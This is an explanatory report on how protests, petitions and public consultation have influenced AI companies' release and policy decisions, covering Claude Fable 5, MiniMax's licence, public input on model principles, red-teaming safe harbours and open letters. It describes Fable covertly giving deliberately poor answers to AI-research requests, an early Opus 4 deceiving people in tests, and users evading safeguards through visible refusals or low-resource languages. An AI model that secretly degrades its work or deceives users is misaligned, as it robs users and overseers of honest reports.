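Many of the objections were about secrecy. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), who develops a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself, wrote that if Fable gave him bad advice, he would not know whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had restricted its answer. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academics could no longer measure the model's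 performance reliably.

Others objected to the limits themselves. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the charge that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Former employees and safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic also objected.

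Late on 10 June, less than two days after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. API customers would get a reason for any refusal. Anthropic noted the change in its revised *System Card* (2026) on 11 June.

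#### What Anthropic did not concede

Anthropic still restricted help with frontier AI development. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would have been much better to drop these refusals altogether. Howard's complaint also still applied, because Anthropic could use the full model for its own research.

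Not everyone thought Anthropic should have given up more. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called the hidden limits a serious mistake but defended Anthropic's right to openly refuse to help build competing frontier models, whether its motive was safety, competition or both.

Making the safeguards visible also meant that ordinary users, including some who had asked for honesty, would get more refusals for a while. Anthropic told developers, in a notice that frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it. To make visible safeguards hard to evade, the company would have to block more harmless requests. It had chosen hidden ones because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. The change was probably still better for users,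 because someone who sees a refusal can appeal or go elsewhere rather than risk acting on a deliberately poor answer.

#### Why the company moved so fast

Evidence that protest caused a reversal is rarely this strong. Anthropic reversed its decision within two days, apologised for the feature people had criticised, and adopted a remedy that a critic had already suggested. That critic, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, had asked on release day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic did not simply detect AI research requests and pass them to a weaker model. Two days later he praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

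Reversing the decision was also fairly easy. The limits affected very little traffic, and Anthropic already had the system for switching users to Opus 4.8. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, a bad time for customers to wonder whether its product was deceiving them. Anthropic didn't cite the filing as a reason, and it may have played no part.

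Users had little chance to see how the new arrangement worked, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in response to the US government's order of 12 June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique that had prompted the government's action in over 99% of cases. The filter addressed the government's concern and was unrelated to the researchers' complaint.

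In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocking than in Opus 5. Researchers had complained about mistaken blocks, but so had many ordinary customers, and Anthropic, which sells access to its models, had its own reasons to stop refusing harmless work.

### MiniMax M2.7 and the meaning of commercial use

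Developers who download a model can also object to its licence. In April 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of M2.7, a model for coding and other work, under what it called a "modified MIT" licence. The standard MIT licence is one of the most permissive in software and allows commercial use. MiniMax's version banned commercial use without the company's written permission, and defined the term to include paid services, commercial APIs and any adapted version used for profit.

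On MiniMax's Hugging Face page, a developer asked whether they would need permission to use M2.7 to write code for a commercial application. Others complained that the files had contained a much more reasonable licence six hours before release, although one of them noticed that it had apparently never taken effect. A contributor to NVIDIA's developer forum made a similar complaint in the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*.

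The busiest thread on MiniMax's page, with 56 replies, accused the company of lying when it used the words "open source". A thread thanking the company for the release drew 11 replies. Commenters were divided, and some told the critics to stop complaining about an expensive model they had received for free.

Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made many of the same objections. Some doubted that the licence had any legal force, since it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. One expected many people to stay with the earlier M2.5, whose weights were already public. MiniMax could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded, so M2.5 competed with the new model.

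Ryan Lee, who handles MiniMax's relations with developers, replied in the Hugging Face discussion that some colleagues had opposed publishing the weights at all, and that this licence was the best result he could get. He agreed that "modified MIT" was a poor name and said he had already changed it. He said MiniMax limited commercial use because other companies had been hosting badly compressed or altered versions of its models, and customers blamed MiniMax for the results. Several developers answered that trademark law would deal with this better, since MiniMax could let anyone run the model but stop careless hosts from using its name.

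Lee also warned the protesters that they might be hurting their own cause, because if an imperfect attempt at openness met with mass anger, colleagues who had opposed the release would cite the thread against the next one. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders can rarely check it because they don't see the internal argument. A staff member in Lee's position also has an incentive to ask for gentler criticism, and the critics had a legitimate complaint about a label that misdescribed the terms.

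#### Did the terms change?

MiniMax changed the terms slightly, then much more for the next model. All three versions of the licence required commercial products to display "Built with MiniMax" and the model's number, but they differed on who needed permission.

| Use | M2.7 at release | M2.7 as revised | M3, the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal coding on one's own machine | Free, but unclear if the code later earned money | Expressly free, including to develop applications | Free if non-commercial |
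| Commercial product, revenue up to $20 million a year | Written permission | Written permission | One-time notice to MiniMax |
| Commercial product, revenue above $20 million a year | Written permission | Written permission | Written permission |

MiniMax's revised M2.7 licence (2026) has a new clause on free uses. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending*, reports that MiniMax added it after the dispute, and that Lee had first assured developers that they could run the model themselves for coding. This republished summary is a weak source on the sequence of events, but the clause matches the developers' question so closely that the dispute probably prompted it. The protesters secured a clarification for individuals, universities and non-profit groups, but businesses gained nothing, and an employee who used M2.7 at work could not be sure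 of qualifying as a personal user.

Small businesses had to wait until M3 for a MiniMax licence that lets them use the model commercially without asking permission. They must display the "Built with MiniMax M3" label and send the company a one-time notice. One critic of M2.7 had proposed something similar, with free use below a certain size and paid licences above it. Lee had feared that protest would prevent another release, but MiniMax still released M3.

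The case that protest led to the M3 terms is weaker, though, because MiniMax didn't give that as a reason and had other reasons to change them. A rival Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, already had a lighter condition, requiring only that very large products display its name. A restrictive licence also drives developers away without any organised protest. One participant in the longest thread on MiniMax's page argued that an unpopular licence had held back Google's Gemma 3 until Google adopted a standard open-source licence for Gemma 4. MiniMax may have learned from developers' complaints why people were avoiding M2.7, but acted because it was losing users.

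A user later asked Lee to apply the M3 licence to M2.7 as well, so that he could use the older model professionally. The request shows that the first revision had done little for people who wanted to use the model for paid work.

### When protest works, and the failures nobody reports

In each reversal the company gave protesters something but kept its main aim. OpenAI still moved most users to GPT-5, Anthropic still refused to help rivals build frontier models, and MiniMax still controlled commercial use of M2.7. Each company also had a ready way to make its concession. OpenAI already had GPT-4o, Anthropic could extend a system it was using elsewhere, and MiniMax only had to add a paragraph to a licence. The petitioners of February 2026 asked for a larger concession. They wanted OpenAI to keep offering a model it had decided to stop supporting in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already made its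 easier concessions, such as extra time and a warmer replacement.

The successful protests also came quickly and from people whose goodwill the company needed. Subscribers could cancel, researchers could damage Anthropic's reputation for honesty, and developers could choose another open-weight model. Surprise probably helped too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice, Anthropic described its hidden limits deep in a long document, and MiniMax gave a restrictive licence a permissive name. Each company could correct how it had treated people without admitting that the underlying policy was wrong.

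A campaign seems most likely to succeed when it starts early, comes from people the company depends on, and seeks a specific change that leaves the company's main purpose intact. This rule is plausible, but it rests on a handful of episodes at three companies. The conditions also tended to appear together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Observers may also judge a concession to be minor because the company made it. If Anthropic had refused to show its limits, they might have concluded that visible safeguards were too much to ask.

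The cases are also a biased sample, because journalists are more likely to report a reversal than a complaint the company ignored. Suppose users start 100 campaigns and ten succeed. If journalists report eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, 47% of the reported campaigns will have succeeded, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

Failed objections are not hard to find if one looks. In 2023 moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums to protest new charges for outside apps, and Reddit kept the charges. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but explained only GPT-4o's removal at length. Any complaints from people who relied on the other three left little record. Partial failures are also easy to miss, because headlines about a company reversing a policy tend to omit the part it kept.

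A fairer test would start with the decisions instead of the protests. Researchers could list every model retirement, licence change and new usage limit at the main developers over a year or two, note which ones drew organised objections and what the objectors asked for, and check the terms again some months later. They would have to count the cases where a company quietly refused as well as those where it publicly apologised, and include the many decisions that companies changed without any protest.

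## What happens when AI companies ask the public for input?

When a company asks for input, it chooses the question, who answers and what to do with the answers, whereas people who petition a company choose their own demand. Companies mainly survey people about how a model should behave, run panels whose members discuss a subject or vote on one another's proposals, and let outsiders test models or report flaws. Surveys and panels have mostly dealt with model behaviour. Testing is more likely to affect a release, because a tester may find a fault the company didn't know about.

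### The public's principles for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input on technology, asked Americans to write such a list. The Collective Intelligence Project said in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles gave the public a direct way to steer a model and made democratic oversight easier.

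In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but screening out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that this kind of training could not deliver, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

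To combine the votes, software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement backed by 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one has the support of 77% of all participants but scores only 0.45. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements, down to a cut-off of 0.723, to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

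*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a group. Blind people scattered across both groups could all oppose a statement and barely lower its score.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained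 why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they did not specify how to resolve conflicts between principles.

Both models were experiments, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Because the company named the source, this is good evidence that the public changed something. However, Anthropic carried only one of the 95 ideas into its products, and it alone chose which one.

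### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings.

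OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec. But OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model may partly have predicted what people like, which makes the 80% figure weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

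The company turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked these drafts against the participants' explanations. The researcher caught points that the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the answers of a much larger group.

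OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the work, gives three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** clearer wording that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, if it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them.
- **Rejected for now:** more political content tailored to particular people. Many participants wanted this, but OpenAI feared individual targeting on a large scale.
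- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, but OpenAI wanted better safeguards first.

Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that Altman defended the decision against heavy criticism. The survey probably had little influence on the decision, because OpenAI had intended to allow erotica before the survey. In January 2026 the company was still promising a version of ChatGPT for adults.

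OpenAI had a fair reason for caution, because participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone who approved of erotica had not weighed it against children's safety. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and it did not check the wording of its proposals with participants. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

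OpenAI did publish the answers, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what its models do. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned participants' reasons into about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. In a test on new answers, participants preferred the one that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A list of criteria can therefore capture some of what people want, but it only roughly predicts what any one person will prefer.

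### Has either company asked about release?

Neither exercise covered whether or when to release a model, or who should have access to it. The 2023 invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* again described public feedback mainly as a way to shape how models behave. OpenAI's consultation on gpt-oss is probably the closest either company has come to seeking public input on a release, but its feedback sessions began after OpenAI had decided to publish.

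Decisions about behaviour and release do overlap. Allowing erotica only for adults, for example, is partly a decision about who gets access to what. But a full release decision can also depend on trade secrets, unpublished test results and details that would help an attacker, which a company can't show to a thousand members of the public.

### AI agents that speak for people

One proposal is to have an AI agent take part in a person's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview someone and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In principle, such an agent could join discussions that use information the company would not share with the person. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

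In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
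| Representative agent | Gave an interview to an agent, which then joined the debate | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy by itself | 6.1 |

The representative agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, but only a little over half of it on the simple rating in the table. Participants rated the agents about as fair as direct discussion.

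Most participants felt accurately represented, and they generally agreed that their agent had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Some were still unhappy. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and another complained of having had no agency. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of participants' preference for direct discussion, so they may simply value taking part. People who are absent from a discussion also have less chance to be persuaded, and participants changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 percentage points on average compared with 15.4 in direct discussion.

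The agents could also be manipulated. In nearly 6,000 discussions on behalf of invented people, an agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. Four in five human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. A company that used this system to consult the public would presumably choose the model, speaking order and length limits, so it could influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

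The experiment does not test whether a company would act on public input. Each human participant interacted only with simulated people, and nobody had to follow the budgets.

### How an outside tester can affect a release

A company can give outside testers access to a model before launch. The testers look for dangerous abilities or ways around the safeguards and report their findings to the company. It can then fix the flaws, restrict access, delay the launch or release the model anyway. Releasing it despite the findings is harder to defend if the testers are free to publish them.

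Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, records one such case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo deserves only part of the credit for the fix, because the version it tested was not final and Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour themselves. It is hard to know how often this happens, since a company can correct a fault before launch without disclosing who found it.

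*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that only some let outside evaluators test models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. They must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, unless they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the versions with the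 fewest safeguards. Evaluators who can use only the finished product may not learn what the model could do if an attacker removed its safeguards. Their role is advisory, and the company still decides whether to launch the model.

### Legal protection and flaw reporting

Many outsiders test models only after release, using ordinary accounts, which can breach the company's terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that those terms generally banned getting around safeguards, even to show that it could be done. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

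The researchers asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue people under US hacking and copyright laws for good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not penalise those people's accounts, and would offer an appeal to anyone penalised by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, so an attacker could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher. No company can promise immunity from criminal prosecution, so part of the protection would have to come from governments.

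More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. The Federation of American Scientists noted that leading companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but that few had kept the promise.

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of their proposal. The draft probably influenced the change, given the timing and the match between the two, but this account comes from the people who made the request, and they found the new wording ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers studied gave researchers full protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names OpenAI and Cohere as partial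 exceptions.

In 2025 several of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, company programmes that would accept reports of more than security faults, and a central body to pass reports on to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Software security has had similar arrangements for years. Without a central body, an AI researcher who finds a way around one model's safeguards may have to work out alone which other companies to warn.

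Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2025, Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI, but not Anthropic, for disclosing information about its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report AI flaws. The final draft of the EU code included secure channels for outsiders to report security problems, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their usual rules, and to support researchers if somebody else pursues a claim.

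This is close to what researchers had requested two years earlier, but it is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled their own programmes more tightly. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and assigns their work, which for some takes as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but wants to coordinate the timing. Such coordination is reasonable while a flaw can still be exploited, but a company could also use it to delay bad news until after a launch.

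### Who chooses the questions?

The best argument for inviting outsiders is that they know things the company doesn't. After release, for example, independent researchers found that people could get past safeguards by writing in languages with little training text. A company's own team is unlikely to include speakers of all these languages. Public input can also help. The 2023 constitution reduced measured bias without making the model less capable.

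Critics answer that the company controls the exercise throughout. Anthropic's researchers supplied the first statements and set the cut-off, OpenAI picked the prompts, and both companies could discard any answer they disliked. Testing programmes have a similar weakness. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get in. If so, a company can hear mainly from people it already trusts and still advertise its programme as open.

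The criticism is stronger against surveys than against testing. If most participants want a rule changed, the company can reply that other considerations outweighed their wishes, and nobody can prove it wrong. But if a tester finds a flaw, other people can reproduce it, and a tester who is free to publish can show it to customers and regulators. So for anyone who wants to influence a release, who picks the testers and whether they may publish matter more than how many people the company surveys.

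Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and non-profit groups decide which researchers get access. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The company would still choose its partners, and Longpre and colleagues warned that this could leave out the more critical ones.

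## Have open letters, protests or complaints to regulators made companies delay or restrict a release?

Many people who want AI companies to slow down are not customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. They can still damage a company's reputation, make its staff uneasy or persuade an official with legal power over it to step in. Appeals to officials have the best record so far of delaying or restricting releases. Open letters and street protests have drawn attention to the risks of AI, but it is much harder to find a release that one of them stopped.

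### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how verification would work.

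No leading company paused. OpenAI kept developing GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which could look like compliance, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk set up an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released its first model in November.

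A company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its rivals, and it had no way to check whether they had stopped too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. This answers only part of the letter, which also called for time for companies to agree on shared safety rules and for governments to build up oversight, and they could have done both without a dangerous model to study.

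The letter had more effect on public debate. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied with their own letter, sharing some of the concerns and calling for a summit of world leaders. A YouGov poll found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. One complaint was that the letter put imagined catastrophes ahead of harms that AI was already causing.

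In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised it. The pause letter may have made the statement easier to sign, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a major public subject. The statement contained no demands on the companies, so their leaders could sign it without changing what their companies did.

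### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In its next large campaign, FLI asked for much more. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Other signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was a national security adviser to Barack Obama. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

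Companies did not adopt the ban. Six days after the statement appeared, OpenAI said it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which it promised to keep under human control. That promise resembles the statement's first condition, but Microsoft would judge for itself whether it had met that condition, and it did not propose to wait for public support.

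The statement named no model, company or date, so it would have been hard to tell whether a company had complied. This generality suited its purpose, because a general demand can unite people who would disagree about a particular release, and the statement was meant to influence governments and public opinion at least as much as companies.

FLI also published a survey in which 64% of American adults thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. The survey came before the statement, so it measures the opinion that campaigners hoped to use, not the statement's effect on that opinion.

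### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Campaigners had a more specific complaint against Google. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, to be open about how they did this, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of Anthropic's system cards.

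| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google published a six-page model card with few details of safety tests |
| 28 April | Google published a fuller account |
| 30 June | About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise |
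| 18 November | Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card on the same day |

In the spring, Google said that the model was still experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But within days of the release, people could use the model for free in the Gemini app. If a company can release a model to the public and still call it experimental, it can decide for itself when its promises begin to apply.

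PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the June protest and the parliamentarians' letter. The letter's signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and independent testers involved, with the dates of their work.

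Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks by outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a safety report, so Google could argue that a late one met their wording. But a safety report is much less useful to customers and officials once the public has had access to the model for several weeks.

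The campaign did not delay Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it began after the release. It cannot have caused the first model card either, because Google had already published both versions of the card by the end of April. Journalists' questions in the weeks after the release are more likely to have influenced them.

With Gemini 3 Pro, Google did most of what the parliamentarians had asked for. It published the model card on the day of release and named the AI Security Institute and several companies among the outside testers, though it did not give the exact dates of their work. However, Google had signed the European Union's code of practice at the end of July, before the letter, and in September California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Both would have pushed Google towards prompt reports anyway. The campaign may have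 sped up the change or led Google to name its testers, but Google did not give it as a reason.

### Protests and hunger strikes

In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike at AI companies' offices. Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the group Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, protested at Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same.

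Trazzi's demand was easier to accept than the 2023 letter, because it asked Google to stop only if its rivals did too. Hassabis did not make the promise. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi wanted to hear, but the question was hypothetical and his answer put no limit on Google's releases. Hassabis had favoured international cooperation on AI for years, so the hunger strike probably did not change his view, though it may have made interviewers more likely to ask about a pause.

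Research on other movements suggests that protest works mainly by changing what voters and politicians do. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, held on 15 April 2009. Rain reduced attendance in some places, which allowed a comparison of similar areas with larger and smaller rallies. Areas with better weather gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively. AI companies do not face elections, so such an effect would reach them only through legislation, probably after years.

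Disruptive tactics can reduce public support. In experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people who read about or watched protests over several causes supported a movement less when its members blocked traffic or damaged property, largely because they found it harder to identify with the protesters. Disruption also attracts more news coverage, so protesters may have to give up some public support to get attention. Stop AI's members, who have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office and accepted arrest, face this trade-off. But the experiments concerned other causes and measured opinions straight after a single exposure, so they are only a rough guide to protests about AI.

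### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its non-profit board later controlled the company that developed and sold its models. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a for-profit company run the business, while the non-profit would hold shares and do charitable work. Critics objected that the people responsible for OpenAI's public mission would lose the power to overrule its investors.

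This gave outsiders an unusual way to challenge the plan, because state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to accept the plan. In April 2025 more than 30 people signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, which asked both officials to stop the restructuring and keep the non-profit in control. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. A separate coalition of more than 50 non-profit and labour groups had petitioned California's attorney general earlier that month.

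On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests, and OpenAI would drop its caps on investors' returns.

#### What the safety committee can do

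The attorneys general accepted the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to conditions. A safety and security committee of the non-profit's board can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board.

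On paper, the committee is one of the strongest checks on release at any large AI company, because it can stop a launch without showing that the launch would break a rule. But most of the non-profit's other directors also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect, so the two boards were not fully separate. Outsiders cannot require the committee to examine a model or explain why it allowed a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or delayed one.

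The power also dated from at least September 2024, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI made the commitment to two law officers, which made it harder to withdraw than an ordinary company policy.

#### How much credit the coalition deserves

The campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for OpenAI's May decision to keep non-profit control. They had asked for this beforehand, and OpenAI mentioned civic leaders when it explained the decision. Their letters also gave the attorneys general legal arguments and evidence that many people cared about the result. But Delaware's attorney general had disclosed in December 2024 that her office was reviewing the plan, and Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. OpenAI might have had to give way even without the open letter.

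The coalition deserves less credit for the committee's power, because the committee could already delay releases and the attorneys general had their own reasons to insist on safety. In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a young Californian's suicide, and warned that the company's safeguards had not worked. The coalition probably helped most by helping to preserve the non-profit board to which the committee belongs. If the non-profit had become an ordinary shareholder, its committee would have had no obvious authority to stop the company's releases.

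### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Anthropic announced a much more visible slowdown on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation and described steps the company was taking on its own, four of which delayed the training or use of a model.

| Decision | Stated purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model from November to January | Better protection for the weights and better alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if progress is too slow |
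| Pause general release of new frontier models | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse | When the filters are good enough |
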